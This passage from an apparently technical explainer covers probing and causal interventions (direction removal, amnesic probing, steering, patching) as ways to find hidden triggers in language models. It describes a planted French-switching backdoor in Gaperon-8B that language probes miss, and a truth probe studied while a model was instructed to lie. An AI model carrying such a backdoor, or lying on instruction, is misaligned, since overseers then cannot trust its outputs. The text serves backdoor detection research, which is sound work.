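for any number c. The probe's score changes with c, but the block's output doesn't (ignoring the step that rescales the vector before each block). If no later block responds to u, and the final step that produces word probabilities doesn't either, the answer can't depend on it. Information can also enter the residual stream too late to affect the answer, as *Probes and Validity* points out.

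### Reading a property that the task doesn't need

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether probes can detect a property that a model doesn't need for its task. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One version of each model learned from ordinary sentence pairs, and another only from pairs in the past tense, where tense can't help distinguish the answers. In one type of network, a probe detected tense with 82.9% accuracy in the ordinary version and 82.8% in the past-tense version, compared with 50% for guessing.

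Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word embeddings. With random initial embeddings, accuracy was about 63% in both versions, still above chance. The past-tense data may not have been entirely past tense, because the rules for sorting it agreed with the benchmark's tense labels only 89% of the time.

Ravichander and colleagues avoided that problem with a synthetic test. The models compared strings of the letters a and b, and the right answer depended only on the first letter of each string. The researchers inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c had no effect on the right answer, but a probe detected it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

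These were small networks trained for a single task. A large language model probably uses a category like mathematics for something, so a test needs to establish whether it uses the category on the prompts under test, and for what.

### Do better syntax probes mean better grammar?

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) examined whether probe accuracy predicts a model's behaviour. They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover the grammatical links between words in a sentence, using 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

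With one data point per model, the probes explained almost none of the differences in BLiMP scores:

| Probe | Adjusted R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between words | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| The same, with an orthogonal transformation | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| Which word each word depends on | −0.033 | 0.998 |

Of the benchmark's 13 kinds of grammar, only the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to gave a significant correlation, with two of the probes. But a control probe trained on similarity of word meaning also predicted scores on one kind, irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation like this isn't convincing.

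The overall result is also limited because the models' total scores lay roughly between 78% and 86%, and a moderate relationship can easily be missed with 32 points in such a narrow range. Comparisons within each model are therefore useful. For four difficult tests, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the one link that mattered, such as the link between "guests" and "donate". In three of the tests, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of the pairs for most models. Unrelated outcomes could easily produce that much agreement. For example, if the probe finds the link 90% of the time and the model is right 60% of the time, they will agree by chance in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases.

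This is evidence against using probe accuracy to predict what a model can do. It doesn't show whether a model uses a particular direction, because nobody changed the activations.

### Removing the probe's direction

The simplest intervention deletes what the probe reads and checks whether the answers change:

1. Divide the probe's weights by their length to get a unit vector, u = w/‖w‖.
2. Run a prompt through the model up to the probe's layer.
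3. Replace the activation vector h with h' = h − (h·u)u, usually at every token position.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the answer with the original one.

For h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the component along u is h·u = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6u from h gives h' = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along u. When the component along u is removed for every prompt, the probe gives them all the same score.

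Any change to the activations can alter an answer, so the investigator has to compare the result with the removal of a random direction. This control is often too mild. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector of length 64 has a typical component of only 64/√4096 = 1 along a random direction. If its component along u is 10, removing u changes the vector ten times as much. A fairer control subtracts the same amount along a random unit vector r:

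h' = h − (h·u)r

The investigator should also test unrelated abilities. If removing the mathematics direction also makes the model write worse recipes, the drop in mathematics scores is weak evidence that the model uses that direction specifically for mathematics.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues popularized this kind of test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed six grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, removed the directions the classifier used, and repeated this on what remained until a new classifier did no better than the majority baseline. Before the removal, BERT was right 94% of the time because the word was visible in the input.

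| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
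| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against a baseline of 59%, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing the information about the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with less than 5 for the random control, so that information did matter.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed too much information by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining the last step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing the relations had also destroyed other information.

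Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the experiment and added a gentler method. It removes one direction per class, the difference between the class mean and the mean of all other classes. Word accuracy after each removal was:

| Property | Repeated removal | Random control | Mean difference | Random control |
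|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the older method, removing random directions lowered BERT's score more than removing the directions found for the property did, in two of the three properties. This is probably because so many directions were removed. For grammatical relations, the method and its random control each removed 779 directions, but BERT's vectors have only 768 entries. Removing that many random directions should leave a vector of zeros, so the control's 4.7% is probably what BERT scores with no information in the vector.

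The gentler method removed only 41 directions for the same property. Its random control did almost no damage, so the drop to 79.5% is good evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. With this method, the 45 parts of speech now mattered more than grammatical relations.

### Incomplete removal

After an intervention with no effect, the information may still be there. Removing the direction of a logistic-regression probe can leave the two classes with different means, and a new probe may then find the category again. Removing the mean difference Δ makes the means equal, because with u = Δ/‖Δ‖,

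Δ − (Δ·u)u = Δ − ‖Δ‖u = 0

Even then, a nonlinear computation might recover the category, as with the countries in the BlueDot puzzle.

Later layers can also recover information removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points. After removal from the upper layers, they lost 17 to 46 points. An investigator should therefore train new probes on the edited activations, both at the same layer and at later layers.

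An effect can also come from only part of the probe's direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to lie about factual statements. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder twice, once by how closely each feature aligns with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to it. The two lists of 200 features had only 22 in common.

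Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of the statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The difference is partly due to selection, since the shared features were chosen in part because they affected the answer. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

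The removal changed the model's answers to 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False", so it pushed the model towards "False" and didn't make it more honest. Tiwari and colleagues checked for damage by counting how many answers were still "True" or "False", and all of them were. But one-word answers are little evidence of whether other abilities were damaged.

### Steering

Steering adds the direction to prompts that don't belong to the category:

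h' = h + αu

The investigator picks a layer and a strength α, adds αu at one or more token positions, and lets the model answer. Suppose mathematics prompts have an average score of 4 along u and other prompts an average of −1. Setting α = 5 moves a typical recipe prompt from about −1 to about 4, the mathematics average. The control adds a random vector of the same length, 5.

Steering has an advantage over removal in a search for an unknown trigger because it might bring out the special behaviour without the trigger. Removal can only stop the behaviour if a test prompt has already set it off.

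Steering along u can also produce behaviour that no prompt would. Suppose some later unit responds only when the score along u is above 20, and real prompts never score above 6. With α = 50 the unit responds, and the model may start producing strange text. That shows what the later layers do with inputs they don't normally receive. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) cites a similar warning from earlier work that such values can activate pathways the network never uses. It helps to keep α within the range of real prompts and report the answers at several strengths.

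Even a moderate α can give a misleading result. Adding a direction for French may make any bilingual model write French, whether or not it has a trigger. The investigator should steer the reference model in the same way, with a direction computed from that model's own activations.

### Patching

Patching copies activations from one prompt into another, so the copied values are ones that the model really produces.

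1. Run a source prompt that shows the behaviour, and save its activation vectors.
2. Run a target prompt that is as similar as possible but doesn't show the behaviour.
3. Run the target prompt again, but replace the vector at one layer and position with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards that of the source prompt.

A copied vector contains everything the model has stored there about the source prompt, including its length and format. The control is to copy from a prompt that has the same wording as far as possible but doesn't set off the behaviour. The investigator can also copy only the component that the probe reads:

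h' = h + ((h_source − h)·u)u

Emneby and colleagues used this swap to test probes that predict a person's year of birth from Llama-2-7B's activations. The model had to complete a sentence saying the person was born in "19…". If the source was someone born in the 1980s and the target someone born in the 1920s, a direction the model uses should move its answer towards the 1980s.

The probe without a penalty on its weights fitted the data best, but swapping along its direction left the squared error relative to the source's decade at 13.7, the same as without a swap. Swapping along the direction of a heavily penalised probe, which fitted the data worse, reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained specifically to change the answer reduced it to 6.4. So the model held the birth year in a usable form, but the unpenalised probe's direction played no part in the answer.

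The reason is visible in the formula for a least-squares probe. Along each principal axis of the activations, the weight is

weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. Take one axis with variance 4 and covariance 0.4, and another with variance 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.1 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the axis that hardly varies. With λ/n = 0.1, they are about 0.098 and 0.01.

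Testing on held-out data revealed the problem for Llama but not for a small transformer, where the unpenalised probe also predicted new data better, yet steering with it had virtually no effect. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by its effect in the intervention, using the same data they reported. Their theory covers probes for continuous quantities and leaves logistic regression to later work, but their main warning probably applies to category probes too, since Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading is rarely the best for steering. Before concluding that a model doesn't use a category, an investigator should try more than one probe, including the difference of means.

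### A French trigger that language probes miss

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* used patching on a real backdoor. The developers of Gaperon-8B planted a harmless trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) during its pre-training. When the trigger follows an English text, the model continues in French. In a test with 100 prompts, the model preferred French tokens to English ones in 98% of cases with the trigger intact, and in 12% when its nine tokens were in random order.

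The researchers trained a language probe at each layer on 30 pairs of English and French sentences. The probes detected ordinary French at every layer. But on triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French was mostly near zero through the middle and late layers, particularly layers 17 to 26, and returned to about 1 only at the very end.

For the patching, they measured the average score that the model gives to a set of French tokens, minus the average for a set of English ones. Call this D. The source prompt contained the trigger. In the target run, they replaced the embeddings of the trigger tokens with random noise, and the model went back to English. The effect of copying a vector is

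recovery = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target)

If the typical value is 5.5 for the source and −0.9 for the target, a patched run that reaches 2.3 has covered 3.2 of the 6.4 between them, so its recovery is 50%.

They first restored only the vector at the last position. This did little in the earliest layers, because the information was still spread over the nine trigger tokens. Restoring the vectors at all nine positions brought the French back almost completely from the first layer on. Recovery from the last position alone rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5, as attention moved the trigger's content to that position. Copying vectors from scrambled triggers in the same way had no effect.

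The reverse test replaced the last position's vector in a triggered run with the one from the noise run, which eliminated the preference for French at every layer. The vector that the probes label English is therefore the one that makes the model write French.

Restoring the vector is better evidence than replacing it, because general damage probably wouldn't make a model more likely to produce French. Replacing the vector could stop the French output just by breaking the model. The noise often did break it, producing repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags in 6 of 10 examples. The researchers therefore repeated the main measurements with the embeddings of common English words instead of noise. Replacing the vector still removed about 95% of the effect, although the output was sometimes nonsense.

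Using noise instead of words made little difference from layer 7 on. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with words, so the estimate of exactly where the trigger's content arrives depends on the method.

The researchers suggest that the signal is at right angles to the model's normal direction for French, but their evidence for this is weaker. Differences between French and English sentences pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5, so layers 16 to 29 had no stable French direction for the signal to be at right angles to.

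A simpler explanation may account for the probes' failure. Their training sentences always continued in the same language. A triggered prompt is mostly English text with a French continuation, so a probe that has learned to detect the language of the text correctly classifies it as English.

The failure applies to linear and small nonlinear language classifiers trained on ordinary sentences. A probe trained to separate real triggers from scrambled ones might well succeed at the last position. The two vectors there must differ, because the later layers turn one into French and the other into English, but a linear probe may not be able to separate them. The study reports no such probe, but the probes Reese and colleagues trained on other triggers usually worked. A probe for the language of the model's next words might also work if its training data included English prompts with French answers.

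A category sweep is less promising because Latin phrases would have high lift in any model, as would the Game of Life grids. Defection probes also have no obvious connection with a switch to French.

### Lift with and without an effect

Measuring lift and changing the activations can give four combinations of results. In this table, "lift" means lift beyond the text-only baselines, and "effect" means that changing the activations changes the answers more than the control does.

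| | Effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Lift** | The model uses the category or something closely tied to it | The category is readable, but there is no evidence that the model uses this direction |
| **No lift** | The model uses something that this probe misses | There is no evidence of a trigger in these prompts |

A probe can show lift, and removing its direction can change the model's behaviour, even if the model has no hidden behaviour. For example, removing a mathematics direction should make any model that uses it worse at mathematics. To be evidence of a trigger, the removal has to affect the special behaviour. In Jane Street's warm-up model, removing a direction would be convincing evidence if it restored the digits of pi where the model used to give the golden ratio and left its answers to other mathematics questions unchanged. This would show that the behaviour depends on that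 direction, but a reference model would still be needed to show that the behaviour came from the suspected training.

If a probe shows lift but intervening on its direction has no effect, the probe may be reading a feature of the prompts that the model does not use, as BERT seems not to use phrase boundaries in its last layer. This is evidence against the direction causing a special behaviour only if the behaviour occurred in the test and continued after the direction was completely removed. If none of the prompts set off the backdoor, the result is not evidence for or against a trigger.

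The language probes on Gaperon are an example of an effect without lift. To find such a case, an investigator must first have two similar prompts that get very different answers. Patching can then show where in the model the difference lies, even if no probe has found it, but can't show that the difference is a backdoor, because an ordinary request to answer in French would also produce an effect.

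If there is neither lift nor an effect, the prompts, layers and directions tested have turned up nothing to investigate further. The model could still have a backdoor whose trigger isn't in any of the prompts.
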